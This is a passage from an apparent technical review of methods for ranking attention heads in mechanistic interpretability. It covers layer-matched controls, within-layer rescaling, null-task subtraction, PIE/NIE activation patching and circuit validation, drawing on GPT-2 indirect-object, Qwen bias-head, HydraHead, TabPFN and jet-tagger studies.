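1. Choose the candidate heads using one part of the prompts, and count how many come from each layer.
2. For each control set, draw the same number of heads from each of those layers, excluding all the candidates and never using a head twice in one set.
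3. Measure the candidates and the control sets in the same way on the other part of the prompts.
4. Report the average and spread of the control sets as well as the p-value, (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1), where *k* is the number of control sets that match or exceed the candidates and *B* is the number of sets.

Both exclusions in the second step matter when several candidates come from one layer. Three of Huang's candidates are in layer 0, which leaves nine other heads in that layer to replace them. If a researcher replaced each candidate separately, the same strong head could replace all three.

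Drawing many control sets can make a comparison look more precise than it is. Huang's candidates allow 84 × 11 × 11 = 10,164 control sets, but all of them come from the same 31 heads. The problem is worse for a single candidate in a layer of twelve heads, which has only 11 possible controls, so the smallest valid p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083. Drawing from those 11 heads 1,000 times could produce a p-value of 0.001 without adding any evidence.

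The third step also depends on the claim. Huang averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time and already had scores for all 144 heads, so the controls required almost no extra computation. For a claim about removing five heads together, the heads in each control set must also be removed together, because heads can compensate for one another.

Controls cannot correct an intervention that changes the wrong activations. The faulty program described earlier intervened after the output matrix, and none of its top five heads were in the corrected program's top five. Its scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the corrected scores and differed from them by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than the average effect of the layer-matched controls. A faulty ranking could still be stable across the two halves of the prompts and beat its own controls, because the same error affects all of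 them. Huang therefore tests the code directly, checking that an ablation changes only the chosen head's part of the input to the output matrix and that removing the ablation restores the original output.

### A control has to match the selection

Layer-matched controls can vary much more than Huang's did. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined a method for finding attention heads that cause socially biased answers. The method asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and labels an answer unfair if it chooses a group and fair if it declines to. It scores each head by how strongly its output points along a reference direction:

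$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \big[(W_O z_r)\cdot v\big]_+^2$$

Here *R* is the set of response tokens, $W_O z_r$ is what the head writes at token *r*, and *v* is the reference, a unit vector built from the first few tokens of the response. The plus sign means negative values count as zero. The method selects heads that rank in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

The original description did not specify which layer the reference *v* should come from, so Alam tried both the final layer and the layer of the head being scored. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each choice gave ten heads, only two of which were in both sets. The heads' average layer was 15.8 with the final-layer reference and 11.5 with the own-layer reference.

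Ablation results also differed between the two readings. Without ablation, the model gave unfair answers to 76.2% of the questions it answered clearly. Ablating the heads chosen by the final-layer reading changed this to 77.5%, with one answer becoming fair and two becoming unfair. Ablating the heads chosen by the own-layer reading raised it to 87.3%, with eight answers becoming unfair and none becoming fair. Whether ablating "the bias heads" has an effect therefore depends on which reading is used to choose them.

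Alam built ten layer-matched control sets for the heads selected by the final-layer reading. These controls don't suit the other selection, whose heads are several layers earlier on average, so Alam doesn't compare the two. Each new set of candidate heads needs its own matched controls.

With nine of the ten control sets in Qwen, the proportion of unfair answers ranged from 64.1% to 100%. With eight sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it ranged from 60.3% to 88.6%. A researcher who used only one control set could have concluded that the selected heads made the model fairer, made it less fair or had no effect. Alam ablated ten heads at once and scored whole answers, which may be why the range was much wider than Huang's.

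Alam left out the remaining control sets because they damaged the model. One made 54 of Qwen's 80 answers impossible to classify. In Llama, a selected set appeared to reduce unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the answers could not be classified, so Alam attributes the reduction to the same kind of damage. Leaving out damaged sets is reasonable if the same rule applies to the candidates, but the results should include the number left out, since it shows how often ablating heads in those layers breaks the model.

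A finding of no effect also needs evidence that the experiment could have detected one. Alam reversed the selection and ablated heads that scored high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Across the two models, 21 answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way, so the same procedure can detect an effect of this size.

### Rival explanations that vary together

Alam also tested whether the head scores measured answer length rather than fairness. Unfair answers tended to be short, since naming a group takes fewer words than declining to choose. Alam scored the heads again after grouping the answers by length instead of fairness. In Qwen, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.95, which suggested that the method had found heads that respond to length.

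Alam showed that this explanation was wrong by asking the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. This produced the short fair answers and long unfair answers missing from the original data. Among the brief answers, length explained only about 1% of the variation in the selected heads' scores. The prompt itself explained 64% of the variation across the four prompts. Alam still could not establish that the heads responded to fairness, because in the brief answers an unfair label almost always coincided with the name of a social group.

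Early heads have more components after them than later heads do, often write smaller vectors, and may attend more by position. A researcher can't tell from a correlation between layer and score which of these differences is responsible, so they have to change one while holding the others fixed. A layer-matched control holds the number of later components fixed, but heads in the same layer may still differ in output size and in how they attend.

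### Subtracting effects where nothing is decided

A layer-matched control compares different heads on one task. Another approach compares the same head when the model is making the decision under study and when it isn't. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used this second approach on Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 attention heads. The model read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. A code such as N18.9 begins with a letter for a broad clinical area, so a single token shows which area the model has chosen.

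At each such token, Saha Roy replaced a head's output with its average over the document and measured how much the model's preference for the chosen token fell. As a control, Saha Roy repeated the procedure at places in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, with a random letter in place of the choice. Even there, 309 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 a significant negative one, together more than a third of all heads. A ranking without this control could therefore be full of heads that affect the output almost anywhere.

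Saha Roy subtracts the control effect from each head's importance:

$$I_c = I_{\text{decision}} - I_{\text{null}}$$

To check the correction, Saha Roy tested one half of the control positions against the other and found no head with a significant effect. Removing the top eight heads by corrected importance took away 62% of the model's preference for the chosen letter, while removing eight random heads took away almost none of it.

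The corrected ranking did not favour early layers. None of the top 40 heads for the first letter was in layers 0 to 11, although an even spread would have put 12 there, and 24 were in layers 24 to 31. We would need the same counts from before the correction to show that the subtraction removed early heads. The measurement also covered only the position where the model chose the letter, so it missed anything early heads did at previous tokens. When Saha Roy examined the 64 tokens before the point where the model could first name the right area, 31 of the top 40 heads were in layers 12 to 23, and none of the top eight was the same as before.

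The random heads in this study came from the whole model. Their small effect shows that the selected heads matter, but not that they matter more than other heads in the middle and late layers.

An important head can rank low after subtraction. A head with an effect of 0.3 on the decision and 0.5 at control positions scores −0.2, below a head with no effect. In Saha Roy's results, removing the bottom 40 heads for the first letter took away 89% of the model's preference, because the set included heads with large general effects. The subtraction also assumes that an effect of 0.3 means the same at both kinds of position, which may not hold if the model is much more certain at one of them.

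### Rescaling scores within each layer

Rescaling needs no extra experiment, which may explain its appeal. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used it in an early study of pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. They estimated how sensitive the model's error was to each head, using absolute values so that positive and negative effects didn't cancel. They then divided each score by the ℓ2 norm of its layer's scores, the square root of the sum of their squares:

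$$\tilde S_h = \frac{S_h}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in \text{layer}} S_j^2}}$$

Other methods divide by the layer's sum or average. These give the same ranking if every layer has the same number of heads. A z-score instead subtracts the layer's average *μ* and divides by its standard deviation *σ*:

$$z_h = \frac{S_h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

We can compare the three methods on a small model with three layers of four heads. All the heads in the first layer have strong effects, only one head in the second does, and only one head in the third has any effect, which is tiny.

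| Layer | Raw score | Divided by layer's sum | Divided by layer's ℓ2 norm | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads strong | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 1.41 |
| | 0.45 (two heads) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −1.41 |
| One head strong | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.73 |
| | 0.02 (three heads) | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Almost no effect | 0.003 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| | 0 (three heads) | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

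All three methods rank the heads scoring 0.30 and 0.003 above the head scoring 0.50. Dividing by the sum or the ℓ2 norm puts the 0.003 head first, though it has almost no effect. The z-score doesn't separate the heads scoring 0.30 and 0.003, and it ranks the head scoring 0.40 last of the twelve, below three heads that have no effect.

The tie at 1.73 follows from the formula. If *k* heads in a layer of *n* share one score and the rest share a lower one, each of the *k* heads has

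$$z = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

Standardising scores within a layer removes information about how large they are. In a layer of twelve heads where the remaining heads have equal scores, a single leading head always gets 3.32 and three equal leading heads always get 1.73 each, whatever the size of the lead. Standardising Huang's scores could therefore lower the three leading heads in layer 0 just because there are three of them.

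Some layers depend on several heads. Michel and colleagues removed all but the best head from one layer at a time in a translation model. Most layers worked about as well with one head, but doing this to the last encoder-decoder attention layer lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points from about 36. A score that compares heads only with others in the same layer could understate the importance of such a layer.

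Patching scores are often negative, so dividing by the layer's sum can also inflate scores when positive and negative values nearly cancel. In a layer with scores of 0.30, −0.29, 0 and 0, the sum is 0.01 and the first head's rescaled score is 30. Using the ℓ2 norm or the z-score avoids this.

Adding a small constant to the denominator of the z-score helps with layers where every head has little effect. With a constant of 0.05, the top z-scores in the three layers become 0.59, 1.23 and 0.04, so the head scoring 0.003 falls to last place. The head scoring 0.30 still ranks above the one scoring 0.50. The choice of constant is somewhat arbitrary, but the variation between repeated measurements is a sensible guide to its size.

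### What rescaling assumes

Within-layer rescaling treats differences between layers as distortions to remove. This can suit pruning, which aims to keep the whole model working. Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, convert scores to z-scores within each layer before applying one threshold to the whole model. They argue that activations and gradients differ in scale between layers, so a threshold on raw scores would remove too much from layers with small scores. But when the aim is to explain one behaviour, a layer with low scores may not be involved.

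The best evidence for within-layer rescaling comes from *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, in which Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways to find heads whose output can be set to zero without harming performance on a multiple-choice exam. Half of the methods divided a head's score by the average for its layer. They note that in Llama-3.2-3B, a head whose value vectors have a length of 1.0 could have the longest in layer 0 but the shortest in layer 27. The average length of a head's output, divided by its layer's average, worked best in 8 of the 14 models and was among the best three scores in 13.

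This result supports rescaling when comparing lengths. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured outputs before the output matrix, where the scale can differ between layers without affecting what the model does. Effects on the logit difference already have a common unit, so the case for rescaling them is weaker. A head can also write a long vector that has nothing to do with the behaviour, so finding the least active heads is different from finding the most important ones.

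Rescaling can also change what a comparison between layers measures. Because residual-stream norms grow with depth, Alam converted the scores for fair and unfair answers to z-scores within each layer, then subtracted one set from the other. If the two sets of z-scores in a layer have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − *r*). A layer therefore stands out when its heads rank differently for fair and unfair answers, even if all their raw scores are small.

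With the own-layer reference in Qwen, these differences were concentrated earlier than an even spread would give, with an average layer of 11.7 rather than 13.5. This early concentration disappeared with the final-layer reference, where the average was 13.6. In Llama, the early concentration was present with both references.

You can't tell from the scores alone whether a layer's heads score high because they contribute more or because the layer has a larger gain. If each score is the product of a head's contribution and a gain shared by its layer, doubling the gain and halving every contribution in that layer leaves the scores unchanged. Any rescaling method calculated from those scores therefore depends on an assumption about the layers, usually that they are equally important on average.

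A null task, in which the model doesn't make the decision, can supply the missing information. Suppose that on this task each of the four heads in the strong layer has an effect of 0.40, and heads in the other layers have none. Subtracting these null effects leaves the strong layer's heads with 0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0.05, so the head scoring 0.30 ranks first. If every head in the model instead has a null effect of 0.02, the strong layer's heads keep 0.48, 0.43, 0.38 and 0.43 and still take the top four places. Rescaling uses only the original scores, so it gives the same ranking in both cases.

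A layer-matched control also hides effects shared by a whole layer. The head scoring 0.50 would hardly stand out from the other heads in its layer, which average 0.43, even if they all took part in the behaviour.

### HydraHead's comparison of selection within and across layers

*HydraHead* offers a rare test of whether ranking heads within layers works better than ranking them across the whole model. It kept full attention for 112 of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B and gave the rest the more efficient substitute mentioned earlier. It chose the 112 heads in five ways and trained a model for each.

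The models then had to find one item of information ("single" tasks) or several ("multiple" tasks) in long texts. The shorter texts have 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, which the original model was trained to handle, and the longer ones have 64,000 to 256,000.

| How the heads were chosen | Single, shorter | Single, longer | Multiple, shorter | Multiple, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four places in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% | 27.4% | 13.7% |
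| Four at random in every layer | 87.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% | 17.4% |
| 112 at random from the whole model | 59.4% | 33.0% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Four highest-scoring in every layer | 91.1% | 65.2% | 35.1% | 16.0% |
| 112 highest-scoring in the whole model | 98.7% | 81.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |

Choosing the highest-scoring heads across the whole model gave the best results on all four measures. It beat choosing four heads from each layer by 16.5 percentage points for single items in longer texts and by 10 points for multiple items. On difficult reasoning tasks the two methods were almost equal, at 31.7% and 31.9%. Taking the same number of heads from every layer therefore discarded differences between layers that mattered for retrieval.

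Few of the heads chosen across the whole model were in its first 18 layers, and the layers that *HydraHead* lists as containing both critical and replaceable heads are all between 19 and 27. This counts against any general rule that head rankings favour early layers. Huang's ranking could still favour them, because Huang lets everything recompute, while *HydraHead* holds later attention fixed in its basic score.

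In the table, choosing four heads at random from each layer is a layer-matched control for choosing the four highest-scoring heads from each layer. Compared with this control, choosing by score improved the results by 4 and 7 points on shorter texts, but made no difference or slightly lowered them on longer texts. The large improvement on longer texts appeared only when the number of heads per layer could change, so it may have come mainly from having more full-attention heads in deeper layers. A researcher could test this by keeping the number of heads that the global ranking gives each layer but choosing the heads at random, since none of the five models was built this way.

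The poor result for random heads from the whole model is also hard to interpret. *HydraHead* suggests that choosing heads this way can leave some layers without any full attention. But with 112 heads chosen at random, at least one layer would be left without any only about 23% of the time. The cause could also be uneven numbers of heads across layers or an unlucky draw. The table gives only one result for each method, and Alam's control sets show how misleading a single random draw can be.

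A further experiment tested a compromise that ranks heads across the whole model but keeps at least one in every layer. The one-per-layer rule made little difference when a quarter of the heads were kept. With an eighth kept, it raised accuracy on single items in longer texts from 58.1% to 81.0%, and with a tenth kept, from 60.6% to 72.7%. Without the rule, nearly half of the layers had no full-attention heads at the smallest size. A purely global ranking can therefore leave out heads from low-scoring layers that the model still needs. But the models were trained further after the change, so the results show which heads are useful to keep in a redesigned model and are only indirect evidence of how the original model retrieves information.

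### What to publish with a ranking

The raw scores should come first because they have a clear meaning and a reader can calculate any rescaled ranking from them. A rescaled ranking is useful next to them because it shows which heads change rank a lot and therefore need an explanation.

| Raw rank | Rank after rescaling | Likely reason | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The head stands out in both the model and its layer | Measure it on a null task to see whether the effect is specific |
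| High | Low | Many heads in its layer have large effects | Measure the whole layer on a null task |
| Low | High | The head leads a layer with small effects | Compare its raw score with the variation between repeated measurements |

Readers need to know which heads were eligible as controls, how many control sets the researcher drew, how many of them broke the model, and whether heads were removed singly or together. The full range of control results is more useful than an average, particularly when there are only about ten sets. If the score uses a reference direction or reference prompts, recomputing the scores with a second reasonable reference shows how much the list of heads depends on that choice.

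Huang's five heads rank highest both across the model and within their own layers, so the remaining doubt is whether they are specific to the task. The most useful addition would be to compare them with neighbouring heads on a second task that GPT-2 small can actually do, such as choosing the right name in the running example. Head 0.10 would be especially interesting because Wang and colleagues found evidence that it contributes to that task too.

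## Testing whether the circuit found is central to the behaviour

Researchers usually build on a ranking by keeping the top heads, looking for connections between them, and naming each one after what it seems to do. They rarely re-examine the heads below the cut-off, so any layer bias in the ranking carries over into the circuit.

### From a top-*k* list to a labelled circuit

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, went through all these steps with a small transformer that decides whether a jet, a spray of particles produced in a collider experiment, came from a top quark. They zero-ablated each of the model's 16 heads and ran their patching experiments only on the six with the largest effects. Two of the six are in layer 0, three in layer 1 and one in layer 3. The other ten heads appear as zeros in the published grid of patching scores, although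 they never patched those heads.

They called head 1 of layer 0 (L0H1) the primary source, the three layer-1 heads relays, and L3H3 the readout. Part of this structure comes from the architecture. A layer-0 head can't receive input from other heads, and a head in the last of the four layers can't send output to any of the other fifteen heads. Almost any six heads spread across the layers this way would look like sources, relays and a readout.

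### The indirect object circuit, traced back from the output

Wang and colleagues repeated the search several times instead of relying on one cut-off. They path-patched every head while freezing the other heads and letting the MLPs recompute. They first measured each head's effect on the logits, then its effect on the inputs of heads they had already found.

| What they patched into | Heads found | What the heads do |
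|---|---|---|
| The logits, at the final "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the name they attend to (Name Movers) |
| | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to (Negative Name Movers) |
| Name Movers' queries | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name (S-Inhibition Heads) |
| S-Inhibition Heads' values, at the second "John" | 0.1, 3.0 | Attend to the first "John" (Duplicate Token Heads) |
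| | 5.5, 6.9 | Attend to the word after the first "John" (Induction Heads) |
| S-Inhibition Heads' keys | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | Do the same as the two groups above, with more diffuse attention |
| Induction Heads' keys, at "went" | 2.2, 4.11 | Record the previous token (Previous Token Heads) |
| The logits again, with the Name Movers knocked out | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Mostly copy names (Backup Name Movers) |

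A list by direct effect alone would have included only the first five heads, all in layers 9 to 11. It would have missed the 13 heads in layers 0 to 8, which make up half of the circuit. The resulting explanation would have said that late heads copy "Mary" into the answer, but not why they copy "Mary" rather than "John". The list would also have missed the eight backup heads, most of which have little direct effect until the Name Movers are removed.

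Working backwards can also miss heads, because it only finds those that feed into something already on the list. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs out of their circuit. The model could still do the task when any single MLP after the first layer was removed, but not when all of them were.

### Two directions of patching, two rankings

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well activation patching recovers these 26 heads. It used two measures that differ only in the direction of the patch. Both are total effects, because neither freezes any later component.

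Let $LD(x, y)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt *x* but one head's output comes from prompt *y*. The pure indirect effect (PIE) puts the head's clean output into the corrupted run:

$$\text{PIE} = LD(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean}) - LD(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted})$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) puts its corrupted output into the clean run:

$$\text{NIE} = LD(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - LD(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted})$$

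The names come from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through a chosen intermediate step from the part that does not. Usage varies. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, defined it as the quantity called PIE here.

The interaction term is the difference between the two:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE}$$

INT measures how much a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. If INT is positive, the head matters more when everything else comes from the clean prompt. If it is zero, the direction of the patch makes no difference.

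Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, like the earlier sentence about Anna, Tom and Paul. These are some of the results, with ranks in brackets:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
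| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 0.10 | Duplicate Token (diffuse) | −0.012 (129) | 0.184 | 0.172 (16) |

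The top ten heads by PIE are all in layers 7 to 10, with an average layer of 8.9. The top ten by NIE are in layers 3 to 10, with an average of 6.3, so reversing the patch shifts the average by more than two layers.

Keeping only the top 26 heads by PIE or by NIE gives two different circuits. The PIE circuit includes only one of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads (5.5, ranked 19th). The NIE circuit includes all nine but leaves out 9.6, one of the three Name Movers. The four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers rank 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th by PIE, but 20th, 15th, 21st and 128th by NIE.

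The Name Movers drop because of what the other heads are doing. In the corrupted run, nothing else is promoting "Mary", so patching in the clean output of 9.9 adds about 2.6 to the logit difference. In the clean run, losing that output lowers the logit difference by only about 0.3, since self-repair can make up for much of the loss. Replacing the output of 9.6 even improves the score.

However, a negative INT doesn't identify which heads can replace one another. Three of the four backup heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were ablated. Head 10.2, whose INT was close to zero, partly compensated for the ablation, with its NIE rising from 0.05 to 0.31.

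The support heads have almost no PIE for a different reason. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for these heads to act on. It also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even if a clean output from head 3.0 steered the Name Movers away from a certain position, they could copy only "Anna", "Tom" or "Paul", none of which counts towards the logit difference. This is probably also why Zhang and Nanda found no helpful heads below layer 9 when they replaced the first two names.

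Path patching independently supports the early heads' role, so their higher ranking by NIE is not a sign of layer bias here. The PIE list, which contains only late heads, would mislead a reader who took it for the whole mechanism. Both lists also rank heads by their average effect across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the variation in PIE between pairs was larger than the average PIE, so a ranking from a handful of prompts could look quite different.

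### The corrupted prompt decides what early heads can show

The size of the interaction depends on how different the two prompts are. Let $\delta_h$ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_r$ the change in everything else in the residual stream at the point where the head writes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_h^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_r$$

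where $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the logit difference, averaged over the region between the runs. If the head or everything else stays the same, INT is zero. It is also zero if the later layers respond linearly, because the two changes then simply add up.

For GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ in a single word. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names.

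But two rankings can agree because both miss the same heads. With swapped names, NIE leaves all four Induction Heads out of its top 26, including 5.5, which is second with unrelated names. An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why. They found that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals, the position of the repeated name and the name itself. By changing each signal separately, they could approximate the logit difference as

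$$LD \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each *S* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the opposite one. If a swap turns every "Mary" into "John" and every "John" into "Mary", the repeated name stays in the same places. The stronger signal is then identical in both runs, and patching can't reveal the heads that supply it.

| Change to the prompt | What happens to the repetition | What early heads can show |
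|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | The match moves from the second name to the first | The work of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, but not what the Previous Token Heads do at "went", before the change |
| "Mary" and "John" trade places throughout | Its position stays the same | Only the weaker signal about which name it is |
| Three unrelated names | It disappears | Nearly all their work if patched into the clean run, and almost none if patched into the corrupted run |

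An early head can score low because the prompts do not differ in the information it might carry. Before interpreting a low score, one can check for this by listing what differs between the prompts at each position.

### L0H1 in the jet classifier

Rai and Ganguly report a direct effect of +4.25 for L0H1 and +0.71 for L3H3. They use the normalised score for ordinary activation patching, where every component other than the patched head processes the corrupted jet. They don't freeze the later components, so these are total effects and don't show that L0H1 writes anything directly to the output.

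The scores are also large because their denominator is tiny. The mean logit difference was 0.021 on clean jets and 0.089 on corrupted ones, a gap of −0.068. A score of +4.25 therefore means a shift of about −0.29, which takes the patched run well past the clean value. For L3H3, the shift is about −0.05. Where the two classes first separated, the logit difference averaged about 3.7 for top-quark jets and −2.5 for other jets. A gap of 0.068 is about 1% of that separation, too small to represent the behaviour as a whole.

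Under zero ablation, L0H1 has only a slightly larger effect than L1H3 (1.49 against 1.47). Rai and Ganguly averaged these figures over five trained models and found almost the same ranking in each. This is surprising, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and would normally differ between training runs. Shared starting weights could explain the agreement. If so, it would be weaker evidence that the pattern is general.

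Rai and Ganguly have better evidence that the first layer matters. They trained a simple classifier to tell top-quark jets from other jets using the particles' vectors. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random top-quark jet above a random other jet, was 0.918 before any attention and 0.971 after the first layer. L0H1 may contribute to that improvement, but it attends mostly to soft, closely spaced particles, about equally in both kinds of jet. Rai and Ganguly think it supplies shared background information that later heads use to pick out the important particles.

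### Layer 0 in TabPFN

TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts values in tables. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a type of attention that has three heads in each of the model's 18 layers. Their two artificial tasks were to predict *ab* + *c* from three numbers and to predict the square of the sum of fifty numbers.

On the first task, ablating head 2 of layer 0 had the largest effect, at 0.076 standard deviations. Ablating head 0 or head 1 had an effect of at most 0.016 in any layer. Patching effects peaked in later layers, at layer 6 for head 2 (0.228), layer 13 for head 0 (0.228) and layer 12 for head 1 (0.196). The layer-0 head may mostly write a constant output that the model always needs, which would show up under ablation but not under patching.

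On the second task, ablating head 2 of layer 16 had the largest effect, at 0.074, so a different head led on each task. Gupta and colleagues describe the two as one head whose peak moves with the task, but heads with the same number in different layers have separate weights. Ablating the layer-0 head still had an effect of 0.066 on the second task, nearly as large as on the first, which again suggests that it does early processing that both tasks rely on.

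The layer alone doesn't explain this head's lead. Head 0 in the same layer concentrated its attention just as strongly, yet ablating it had almost no effect. This is a small control, though, because there were only two neighbours to compare. Both tasks involve arithmetic on random numbers, so the head could be specific to that kind of task.

### Five tests and how to read them

The tests below are ordered from the easiest to run to the most informative. The first three mainly distinguish layer bias from a real contribution to the behaviour, and the last two distinguish processing that many behaviours share from a role specific to this one.

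| Test | Points to bias | Points to shared groundwork | Points to a specific role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the early heads together | Little is lost and nothing takes over | The model gets worse at predicting text generally | The model still predicts a name, but often the wrong one |
| Keep only the circuit, with and without the early heads | It works equally well without them | It fails without them | It fails without them |
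| Compare with sets of the same size from the same layers | Other sets do about as well | The early heads do clearly better | The early heads do clearly better |
| Try other prompts and an unrelated task | The heads lead with only one type of patch or corrupted prompt | They do the same work on unrelated tasks | They matter for many versions of this task but little for others |
| Trace the path to the output | Their effect is spread thinly or later layers erase it | They feed components that many tasks use | They feed the heads that choose this answer |

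The entries are for the indirect object task, but the reasoning carries over to others. Few heads will match one column in every row.

### Removing the set and keeping only the set

A small effect from removing a group of heads doesn't prove that the group is unimportant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They had to repeat the path patching without those heads to find the other heads that had compensated.

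Testing components one at a time can also hide how much they matter together. On a task where GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence with a later year, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate drops (0.891), because each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other.

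Dividing the loss from removing a circuit by the loss from removing every head can misrepresent how central the circuit is, because the effect of the other heads can depend on whether the circuit is present. On the indirect object task, removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while removing only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already gone, because without the circuit those heads shift the model's output towards the wrong name.

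A coding error can also distort the results of group removal. In the jet classifier, Rai and Ganguly report that removing L0H1 and L0H2 together reduced performance by 0.732. Their other figures imply reductions of about 1.51 for L0H1 alone and 0.73 for L0H2 alone. The joint reduction therefore matches that for L0H2 alone, and the other same-layer pairs follow the same pattern. They interpret this as redundancy, but code that switched off only one head of each pair would produce the same numbers.

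The opposite test is to knock out everything except the circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A simpler circuit with half as many heads, which left out the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score. Matching that score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, against an original logit difference of 3.56.

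A circuit can outperform its model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so that both names appear twice. The model's logit difference fell to 2.118, but the circuit alone scored 2.722. With two extra mentions of "Mary", the model scored 1.227 and the circuit 3.174. The knockout had cut the early heads off from every token except the second "John", so they could detect only the repetition of "John", which is always the wrong answer. When a circuit scores above 100% of its model's performance, the knockout may be revealing the answer.

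The result for L0H1 needs a different control. Keeping it as the only active head gave an AUC of 0.868, which Rai and Ganguly report as 88.6% of the full model's 0.979. Guessing would give 0.5, so the model retains about 77% of its performance above chance. Even that may not be due to L0H1, since their simple classifier reached 0.918 before any attention. To find out what L0H1 adds, they would need to run the model with all 16 heads off, and then with each other layer-0 head as the only active one.

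### Sets of equal size and layer make-up

Patching a large set of heads can restore a lot of the behaviour simply because the set is large. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds heads from descriptions of what they do. On the indirect object task, patching the 30 heads it selected restored 41% of the logit difference, compared with 23% for 30 random heads. Seven reference heads from layers 7 to 9 of the published circuit restored only 12%. Without accounting for set size, the random heads would have looked about twice as important as the reference heads.

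Rai and Ganguly compared their six-head circuit with 200 random sets of six heads. The circuit's AUC was 0.953 and the random sets averaged 0.869, but eight of the 200 did at least as well. The random sets came from the whole model, whereas five of the circuit's six heads are in the first two layers. If early heads tend to be useful, that alone could explain much of the circuit's advantage.

A layer-matched control that excludes the circuit's heads is impossible, because three of the four heads in layer 1 belong to the circuit. But there are only 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 ways to choose two heads from layer 0, three from layer 1 and one from layer 3, so Rai and Ganguly could test them all. If most of the 96 scored around 0.95, the choice of layers would matter more than the choice of heads.

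### Other prompts and an unrelated task

Rewording a task tests whether a circuit applies beyond one template. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on their prompts with extra mentions of "Mary" and found the same 26 heads each time. The only additions were 10 or 20 connections from the extra mentions to the early heads.

The circuit can also be tested without patching. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues found that with an extra "Mary", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" lowered the figure to 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that detecting repetition is central to the behaviour.

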